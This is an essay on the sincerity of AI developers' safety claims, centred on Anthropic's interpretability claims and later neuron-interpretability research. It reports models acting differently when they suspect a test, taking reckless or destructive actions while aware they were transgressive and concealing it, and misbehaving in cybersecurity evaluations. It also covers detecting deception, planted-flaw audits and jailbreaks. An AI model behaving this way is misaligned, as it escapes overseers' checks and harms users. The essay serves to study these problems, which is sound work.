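# Does it matter whether an AI developer sincerely believes its safety claims?

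## What does it mean to call a safety claim sincere?

A safety claim is any public statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about the risks of its systems or how it manages those risks. The large AI companies often make such claims, and some are strange for a business to make because they are warnings about its own product.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main example here. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Amodei wrote that nobody understands how these models work, that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he found it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how they work by then. In January 2026 he was warning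 of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic continued to build more powerful models throughout this period.

If a company sincerely believes its safety claims, its warnings may be more credible, or it may be less to blame if something goes wrong. Its sincerity might also make no difference that matters to anyone outside the company. We need to know what it means for a company to be sincere before we can tell whether its sincerity matters.

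Continuing to build AI does not by itself prove that a developer's warnings about it are insincere. Amodei also wrote that people can steer the technology's progress but cannot stop it. Someone who believes that powerful AI is dangerous, but that it will arrive whatever one company does, can build it without contradicting themselves. The belief that it will arrive anyway is convenient for an AI company and may be false, but neither of these makes it insincere.

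### Sincerity and accuracy

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), divided truthfulness into two virtues, sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity means that "what you say reveals what you believe". Accuracy is the care a person takes, before speaking, to make sure that what they believe is true. To cover promises as well, sincerity here means saying what one believes or promising what one intends.

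Williams noticed that nobody can define accuracy without mentioning truth, whereas a definition of sincerity need mention only the speaker's beliefs. A perfectly sincere person can therefore be wrong about everything. Even adding accuracy does not guarantee truth. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a member of a primitive society who shouts that a bear is coming, but each time it is an enemy in a convincing bear costume. The lookout is sincere and has taken reasonable care, yet the warning is false. A developer could be in the same position if it tested a model honestly and thoroughly and the model then behaved differently in the world.

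Accuracy also takes time and effort, which Williams called an "investigative investment". Inquiry into hard questions rarely ends in certainty, so everyone stops somewhere. People who stop usually do not know what they have left unexplored, and they can easily persuade themselves that they have done enough when their real reason for stopping is something else. Williams's simplest example of such a reason is laziness, and a developer's release date could be another.

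A selfish motive is compatible with both sincerity and accuracy. Williams discussed James Watson and Francis Crick, who wanted fame and a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. He saw no corruption in that, because the fame would come only if they had found the truth. Amodei says openly that Anthropic hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and he can still believe everything he says about interpretability. A financial motive threatens accuracy when the developer would make money whether or not the claim is true.

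### The sincerity condition

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) gave the standard explanation of why insincerity is a fault in the speech itself, and not only in the speaker's character. Austin argued that some utterances perform acts. For example, a person who says "I promise" in the right circumstances is making a promise, not describing one. If the speaker breaks certain rules, the act misfires. A man who already has a wife, for instance, does not marry by going through the ceremony again. If the speaker merely lacks the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for, the act still succeeds, but the speaker has abused the procedure.

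An insincere promise is still a promise. Austin scorned the idea that the real promise is an inner act. That idea would give an excuse to Hippolytus, who in Euripides' play swore with his tongue but not his heart, and to any bigamist or defaulting gambler. Austin held instead that "our word is our bond". A safety commitment therefore binds the AI company that makes it, whether or not anybody there meant it at the time.

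Austin found the same insincerity in the statement "it is the case but I do not believe it" as in the promise "I promise but do not intend". John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) extends this idea to speech acts in general. In his scheme, each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, such as belief for an assertion or intention for a promise, and the speaker is sincere if they are in that state. Philosophers call this the sincerity condition.

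Austin distinguished sincerity from being right. A person can sincerely believe something false or intend to do something that isn't feasible. An adviser who honestly recommends a ruinous course has given bad advice but has not been insincere. A broken promise also doesn't show that the speaker never meant it, since Austin counted failing to follow through as a separate fault from lacking the intention at the start.

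### Lying, misleading and bullshit

The familiar way to fail the sincerity condition is to lie. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner named Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue. By bad luck the comrade is there, and the guards find him.

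A speaker can also deceive without saying anything they disbelieve. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with him last night. Similarly, a developer might truthfully announce that outside experts spent a month testing its new model and found nothing dangerous, but leave out that they had an earlier, weaker version. Some philosophers would call this lying, though it doesn't meet the traditional definition. Williams, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treated it as a failure of sincerity because a hearer inevitably relies on "more than what he said". That seems the right approach for safety claims, which often come from people who choose their words carefully. The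 test of sincerity has to cover what the speaker is trying to get the audience to believe, as well as what they literally say.

The traditional definition of lying does not cover omissions, so a developer that discovers a fault and publishes nothing has not lied, though it may have done something just as bad.

A speaker may also not care whether a claim is true. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) describes a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. He wants the crowd to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive them about American history, and he doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt took this indifference to be the essence of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the facts to steer people away from them, whereas a bullshitter hides their indifference to the facts. Bullshit can be polished, as in Frankfurt's examples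 of advertising and public relations, and it can even turn out to be true.

Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not know. AI executives are in this position more than most, because interviewers and legislators ask them how dangerous the next model will be or when some technical problem will be solved, and it is hard to say "no idea" in public. Unlike a developer that lies about a model's safety after reading the test results, one that bullshits about it may never have looked at them. Both are "cynical developers", meaning that they make safety claims for advantage and either disbelieve them or do not care whether they are true.

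### When the speaker has been persuaded first

Self-deception is harder to classify, because self-deceived speakers believe what they say. Williams explained why this state is so stable. People cannot simply decide to believe something, because if they knew that a belief came from their own wishes, they would also know that it did not depend on the facts. The origin of a wishful belief therefore has to stay hidden, even if the person is aware of the wish. In Williams's example, a bereaved mother knows she wishes her son had survived the crash, but she cannot see that this wish led her to believe he did. An executive may likewise know that they want the new model to be safe enough to sell, without seeing that this wish led them to believe it is. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means forming beliefs under the influence of what one wants to be true. The stock example in philosophy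 is W. K. Clifford's shipowner, who talks himself into trusting an unsound ship.

If we follow Williams, a self-deceived developer is sincere, and the main charge against it is a lack of accuracy. Self-deception could also be seen as lying to oneself, and so as an inward kind of insincerity, but Williams preferred to ask where the fault lies. When one person deceives another, people try to reform the liar and also tell likely victims to be more careful. A self-deceived person is both deceiver and victim, and has failed at least as much in the victim's prudence as in the deceiver's honesty.

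Calling a claim "sincere" is therefore weaker praise than it sounds. Frankfurt went further. He criticised people who give up on describing the world correctly and settle for being true to themselves, as if their own minds were easier to know than anything else, and he concluded that "sincerity itself is bullshit". That is too strong here, since a company that believes its warnings plainly differs from one that does not. But the line between them is not sharp. An executive who never orders a test because they suspect it would go badly still believes what they tell the public, but only barely. What a company believes as an organisation may also differ from what its members believe.

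### Five kinds of safety claim

Sincerity requires different beliefs for different kinds of claims. Safety claims come in five kinds, and Amodei's essay has something close to an example of each.

1. A problem is important. Amodei called interpretability "arguably more important" than the stream of new model releases. To be sincere he must actually rank it that way, and not merely think it a respectable thing to say. Hardly any event could prove him wrong, so a cynical developer runs little risk in making a claim like this.
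2. Researchers have made progress. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Here a sincere speaker must believe the number and also the impression it leaves. Amodei added that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so that the team had found only a small fraction. Without that addition a true figure could easily have misled.
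3. A system is safe enough. Amodei wrote that models did show unexpected behaviours, but "none that have yet risen to major levels of concern". This is a verdict, like a jury's or an umpire's, and Austin remarked that the whole point of a verdict is to be correct. The speaker must believe that the danger lies below some line, and that the line is in a sensible place. They must also be as confident as they sound, which is not easy here: the same essay concedes that it is hard to know for sure how dangerous the models are.
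4. A result will come by a date. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means by some point between 2030 and 2035. Someone who privately gave it one chance in three and used those words would be insincere, even if the result then arrived on time.
5. The company will do something. Anthropic, he wrote, is "doubling down" on interpretability. In part that describes the present, and in part it announces an intention to continue. Sincerity requires the intention at the moment of speaking, along with a belief that the plan is feasible.

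One sentence in the essay falls between a forecast and a promise. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A person can sincerely hold a goal they expect to miss, as long as they intend to try and think success is possible. This may well have been Amodei's position, since he forecast that a similar but more demanding result would come in 2030 at the earliest.

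Searle describes a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may match word for word. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the word, but the man cannot fix his own mistake by editing his wife's list. A forecast is like the detective's list, which has to fit the world, while a promise is like the shopper's list, so if the company's conduct does not fit the promise, the conduct has to change. A goal is also like the shopper's list, except that the company does not owe anyone the result.

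| What the company says | It is sincere if | If 2027 ends without the result |
|---|---|---|
| "We aim to have this by 2027" | it intends to try and thinks success possible | it missed its goal |
| "We expect to have this by 2027" | it thinks success likely | it misjudged |
| "We undertake to deliver this by 2027" | it intends to deliver and thinks it can | it broke its word |

These are easy to confuse in English because "we will have this by 2027" can mean any of them. Austin saw that "I shall" expresses an intention, but he was unsure exactly what goes wrong when the speaker then fails to act. He observed that people who want to be clear replace "I will" with "I intend" or "I promise". A company has some reason to leave its meaning vague. Its audience may hear a promise and trust the company accordingly, and if the company misses the date, it can reply that it only ever had a plan. This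 can happen without anyone intending it.

### Sincere or cynical, right or mistaken

Whether a developer means a claim is one matter and whether the claim is correct is another, so there are four combinations. Take the claim that interpretability is crucial to making AI safe:

| | The claim is right | The claim is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere developer | It believes that interpretability is crucial, and so it is | It believes that interpretability is crucial, but the danger lies elsewhere |
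| Cynical developer | It makes the claim to win trust or customers, and the claim happens to be true | It makes the claim to win trust or customers, and the claim is false |

A "sincere but mistaken developer" believes its safety claims, but some of the important ones are false. A promise is mistaken if the company cannot do what it intends, or if doing it would make nobody safer. A cynical developer can happen to be right, as Ibbieta was. For example, a company might praise interpretability purely for publicity and be correct about its importance.

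The grid does not account for accuracy. The lookout fooled by the bear suit and the executive who never ordered the test are both sincere, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, both are mistaken, although only one of them took any care. The grid also classifies each claim separately, so the same developer might be sincere and right that interpretability is crucial, sincere and mistaken about when it will work, and cynical about a target it announced because a competitor had one.

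## What has Anthropic said about interpretability, and how have its claims fared?

By December 2026, Amodei's essay was twenty months old, which is long enough to start checking its claims about why interpretability matters, when it will work and when powerful AI will arrive. He based them on a particular view of what goes on inside a model, and some researchers now think that view was wrong.

### How researchers look inside a model

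Much of a large language model consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier layers and produces one number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is strong. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Understanding a neuron therefore means finding out what makes it fire and what it adds when it does. Training sets the patterns automatically, and no engineer decides what a neuron should be for.

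Interpretability would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one concept. Researchers found some neurons like this in early image models, such as a car detector that responded to wheels underneath. But Amodei wrote that when Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, it found that the vast majority of neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

Anthropic's explanation was superposition, in which a model uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In an example from *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview of the field, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This gains nothing with three neurons, but tens of thousands of neurons could represent millions of concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,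 2022), which Amodei co-wrote, explored the idea.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations in one part of the model, x, and rebuilds it approximately as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed combination of neurons, each f measures how strongly that combination is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many combinations at once, so only a few f's are above zero for any piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts that make one f high and try to name what they have in common. These combinations are the "features" that Anthropic counted in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which stood for genres of music that express discontent.

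Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a group of features that affect one another in sequence. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which Anthropic had found a small number by hand. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the circuits research, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

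### Is interpretability as important as Amodei said?

The essay's main argument is about deception. A developer can test a model for deception by talking to it and watching what it does, but Amodei compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but it would be unwise to rely on it. If researchers could read the model's internal computations, they would have a check that did not depend on the model's good behaviour.

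He thought this check would work only if developers kept it separate from training. If they trained a model until its internals looked safe, it might learn to look safe without being safe. He therefore recommended treating interpretability like a hidden exam, which becomes less useful if the student sees the questions too often.

Amodei had other reasons too. Interpretability might let developers block every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), whereas they now have to find each one by trial and error. It might also help people judge whether an AI system is sentient, since developers could accidentally train a suffering system to claim that it was fine. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet published by Anthropic itself, also calls it "a fundamental problem for AI safety" that nobody understands how these models work.

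Later evidence supports Amodei's distrust of outward behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Both said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suspicion makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

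Interpretability has also revealed things that are hard to learn from behaviour. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the report on testing published with the models, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers regularly found internal evidence of rule violation and concealment during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them.

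Amodei hoped interpretability would find this kind of thing. But examining an action that already looks bad is easier than scanning a whole model for unknown faults, which is what he meant by an "MRI for AI".

Interpretability plays a smaller part in Anthropic's published risk assessments than the essay might lead readers to expect. The *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether earlier Claude models might have had bad aims and hidden them for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, mainly because it did not think those models were capable enough to hide such aims without slipping up. It added that it was "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability-based investigation it had done.

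Amodei also guessed that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company explained that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Those incidents were hardly a smoking gun in Amodei's sense, but the models' misbehaviour was alarming enough to change the rating without any need to look inside them.

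None of this refutes the claim that interpretability is important. Amodei said in a footnote that he did not regard it as the only way to reduce risk, and a company can believe a tool will be crucial for future models while getting limited use out of it today. But he expected "brain scans" to become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models. Interpretability is currently one source of evidence among several, along with monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing.

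### The race against AI progress

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. By his forecasts, interpretability was losing, because AI systems he likened to a "country of geniuses" could arrive by 2027, at least three years before a reliable MRI for AI. If both forecasts are right, companies will be able to deploy those systems without understanding them, which he called basically unacceptable. He wanted more research to close the gap. He also wanted export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability.

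The forecast about AI looks accurate so far. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

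Anthropic also included a warning of this kind in its filing to sell shares to the public. According to the newsletter *AI #193*, the company wrote that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In September, however, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers. The geniuses Amodei predicted had not arrived by then, but a year remains in the window he gave.

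His view of slowing down may also have changed. In 2025 he doubted that companies could slow AI development to address risks, even within democracies, and likened the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". Anthropic now plans to publish a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to. Its reason is that automated AI research could outpace governance or safety measures.

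The bet on interpretability itself won't be settled until at least 2030, but Anthropic has made optimistic claims about the field before. In 2023, after its first success with sparse autoencoders on a small model, it said the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science", as quoted in a later post titled *Towards Monosemanticity*. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who pioneered the field, similarly said that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", according to *What are polysemantic neurons?* Sparse autoencoders then ran into trouble on larger models, partly for scientific reasons.

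Anthropic's language also varied. In the same year that Amodei wrote in an essay that he felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", the *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* announcement described interpretability as "one of the highest-risk, highest-reward investments". Both statements may have been sincere, since it is possible to bet strongly on a high-risk project, but someone who read only the essay would be more confident about interpretability than someone who read only the announcement. In October 2026, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay broadly hopeful about the latest research, still described the field as "very far from being solved".

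One change in the bet's favour is that AI agents can now do much of the tedious work. The hours of human effort that each short prompt needed in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what will be feasible in 2030.

### What happened to the 2027 goal?

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It is hard to tell whether the company has met a goal like this, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model from which to work out what share a method finds. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means the beginning of the year or the end.

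The practical alternative is to plant flaws in a model and test whether people can find them. Amodei described an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. Amodei did not say how they would have done without the tools. To measure progress towards the goal, Anthropic could repeat the exercise with many different flaws and count how often the teams needed interpretability tools to succeed. Even then, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

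In May 2026, Anthropic's roadmap listed one goal under alignment, which means making sure that models behave as intended. The goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and had a target date of 1 October 2026. As part of this goal, Anthropic promised to assess its models' behaviour systematically, include findings from interpretability in these assessments, and test its methods on intentionally misaligned models. But it set no standard for how well interpretability had to work.

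On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported on the results and retired the goal "in its current form". It had done what it said it would on interpretability. Interpretability methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from them. It had also tested its arguments on intentionally misaligned models, though "not as extensively" as it had intended. It had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

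Anthropic said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals are most effective. For now, the roadmap has dated targets for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment, apart from a standing commitment to keep the public constitution up to date.

Neither the May nor the October roadmap mentions the 2027 detection goal, even to say that Anthropic has dropped it. The company redacts parts of the public roadmap, so there may be an internal target. But in the public version, the chief executive's goal has given way to a more modest commitment that interpretability should contribute to the assessments. Anthropic kept that commitment, as outsiders could check by reading the system cards. Nobody could check in the same way whether it had met the goal of detecting "most model problems".

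### Could interpretability reliably catch a deceptive model?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in response to the essay that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, although he used to believe it would.

Nanda found the reasoning behind that belief simple and compelling. A sufficiently clever deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but it seems much harder for it to fake its own internal computations. He objected that people who argue this way notice the deep flaws in tests of outward behaviour but forget that interpretability has deep flaws too. Superposition makes the internals hard to read, and the best tools always have some error, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot be confident that there is none, even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

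Nanda also thought that people underrated what researchers can learn without examining a model's internals. They can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, or edit that reasoning so that the model continues as if it had already concluded that it was not being tested. They can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies in the answers. They can also set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

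He still wanted researchers to pursue interpretability as one of several imperfect methods, because it is likely to fail in different ways from the others, and a model would have to get past all of them. He was less sure of his forecast than of his criticism of current tools, since large numbers of AI systems doing research might find something that humans have not.

Nanda originally set out to refute the claim, which he attributed to Amodei, that interpretability is the *only* reliable path to detecting deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he saw that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make a claim that strong. He apologised and changed the framing of his argument, but stood by its contents.

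After the correction, the two are closer than they first appear. Both want several methods, and neither trusts outward behaviour alone. They still disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, and they may not mean the same thing by "reliable". Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for AI far more intelligent than people. A method that detected most model problems could fall well short of that, because it might find nine flaws out of ten and miss the one model that was competently hiding something. Nanda could therefore still be right even if Anthropic met its 2027 goal in full.

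The record of sparse autoencoders supports his case. By 2024 and 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model were getting different results. Features were also vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers who tried to use the maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was among those that published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025.

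The usual simpler method is a linear probe. A researcher collects examples in which the model is processing, say, a lie, averages the activations, and checks whether new activations point in the same direction. It is discouraging when an elaborate map of a model's concepts performs worse than this. But the maps were meant to reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do and lie detection doesn't test.

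Some newer work does look for the unexpected. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using individual neurons for safety work. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a familiar disappointment, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods that developers use to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model like that could easily have passed a behavioural test.

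### The neurons may have been readable all along

Shone and Dunlap could use individual neurons because researchers have been changing their minds about whether neurons can be interpreted. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that researchers can trace circuits using neurons directly, because neurons describe what a model is doing as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do.

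The boldest version came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that neurons are mostly understandable as they are, and that the field misread its most important evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The mixture looked arbitrary for years, until he spent a few seconds asking what the pictures had in common and noticed a V shape.

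Cammarata found that some neurons in language models grow offshoots during training. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the beginning and the end would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

A technical companion followed in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Two weeks later Anthropic published its own re-examination by Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The three pieces of research measured different things:

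| | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations makes the model's predictions only 2.9% worse; from a short description of a neuron, an AI judge can tell with 95% accuracy whether it will fire in a passage, compared with random text |
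| Shone and Dunlap | Open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |

A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, since Cammarata counted strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He warned against relying on the 90% figure because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as "one thing". He removed the number at one stage, but put it back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

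The improvement since 2023 is the figure most likely to mislead. That year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning, but both the tools and the standard have changed. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, similarly criticizes the popular comparison between the old 1.7% and the new 90%, which also involves different models.

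Shone and Dunlap's work suggests how careful people could have got this wrong. They found a neuron that fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Gospel writer. In both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", but anyone who looks only at what makes it fire will see a meaningless mixture. Amodei's description of neurons was therefore a fair account of what researchers saw when they looked at what makes neurons fire, but it may have been wrong about whether anyone could understand them.

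People disagree about how much this helps with safety. An OpenAI employee thought people might remember Cammarata's essay as a major moment in scientific history. Nanda found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the neurons he gave as examples still had more than one. He also told Hindustan Times that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with one that represents socks. The example is silly, but the difficulty is real because the number of combinations is enormous.

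testingthewaters (2026) raises another doubt in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which compares the Goodfire results with the reasons for starting the field. Researchers wanted to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations and, if possible, anticipate it. A description that predicts what a neuron does across a large collection of ordinary text may not predict what it does in a situation unlike any of that text, where a dangerous model would be most likely to surprise people.

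The new findings don't weaken Amodei's case for the importance of interpretability, and they make his bet more likely to succeed, because one of the main obstacles he described may be much smaller than he thought. If Cammarata is right, Amodei was sincere but mistaken about neurons, and so was most of the field. Researchers had studied the question for years and had no obvious reason to want the answer they reached. Their sincerity did not prevent the mistake, and people found it by looking again with better tools.

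### The commercial motive and the call for help

Amodei hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, mainly in industries where companies need to explain their decisions. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, for example, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. He goaded his rivals by saying that any competitor who did not want Anthropic to have this advantage should invest more in interpretability too.

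Investors had valued Goodfire, which does this kind of work, at $1.25 billion by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Its researchers therefore have a financial interest in reporting that neural networks are easier to understand than everyone thought, just as Anthropic has one in saying that interpretability is crucial. Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result at a different company, which is some reassurance, although Anthropic also benefits if interpretability turns out to be tractable.

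In the essay, Amodei also asked academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability. He thought it suited them because it resembles basic science and much of it does not need huge amounts of computing power. He especially wanted neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from an artificial network than from a brain. He complained of "cultural resistance" in academia, citing reports that a major machine learning conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on flimsy grounds.

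People outside Anthropic have already changed what the field believes about neurons, largely by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the large companies knows whether the same techniques work on models whose designs are secret, but thought it reasonable to expect that some do. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's claims about neural networks in general, but they need its permission to check its claims about Claude's internals. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than external evaluators usually get.

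## Can a company believe anything, and whose belief counts?

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* under his own name, so its sincerity depends on what he believes. Many of Anthropic's safety claims have no individual author. When a system card gives the company's estimate of a risk, some employees probably disagree with it. If sincerity means saying what one believes, the estimate can be sincere only if a company can have beliefs.

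If companies have no minds and only people can be sincere, then a company cannot lie. Hyska (2023) points out in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that nobody could then ever hold a company responsible for lying. Leaving this question vague lets companies choose whichever answer suits them. Volkswagen blamed "a couple of software engineers" for its cheating on emissions standards. National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame.

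Philosophers call a belief held by an organisation a group belief. It may differ from what the individual members believe, and philosophers disagree about what a group must do to have one.

### Counting heads or taking a position

Anthony Quinton thought that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) quotes him calling talk of a group's beliefs "plainly metaphorical". On this view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws only means that most industrial workers are. This is called the summative view because it adds up individual beliefs.

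If Quinton was right, an anonymous staff survey could reveal what Anthropic believes about interpretability. But the survey would give a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the chief executive's. It would also turn up beliefs that have nothing to do with the company. Most employees might expect the same party to win the next election, but it would be odd to say that Anthropic does.

Margaret Gilbert proposed instead that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to treating it as the group's view, whether or not they believe it themselves. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's article *Group belief* illustrates this with a philosophy department that has one graduate place left. Everyone agrees to let "Jane Smith is the most qualified" stand as the department's view, although each member privately thinks only that she is the candidate the administration is most likely to approve.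 The department then recruits her heavily and defends her to the administrators. The natural explanation is that the department believes she is the most qualified.

An employee who speaks for a company at a conference often gives the company's position, and nobody assumes the employee privately agrees with every word.

### Three managers and a model

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed another way a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three managers have to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. They agree that it is safe if and only if the model will behave well by itself and the safeguards will stop people from misusing it.

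| | Will the model behave well? | Will the safeguards stop misuse? | Is it safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Lena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The managers will hold the model back if they vote only on whether it is safe to release, but they will release it if they vote separately on its behaviour and its safeguards and infer from those results whether it is safe.

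This problem, called the discursive dilemma, gets worse with more questions. Suppose the managers also require that the company be able to withdraw the model quickly in an emergency, and each manager thinks a different one of the three requirements is unmet. All three now think the model is unsafe. Yet a majority of two to one still judges each requirement met, so a company that voted on the requirements would release a model that none of its managers thought was safe.

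Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining people's judgements can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
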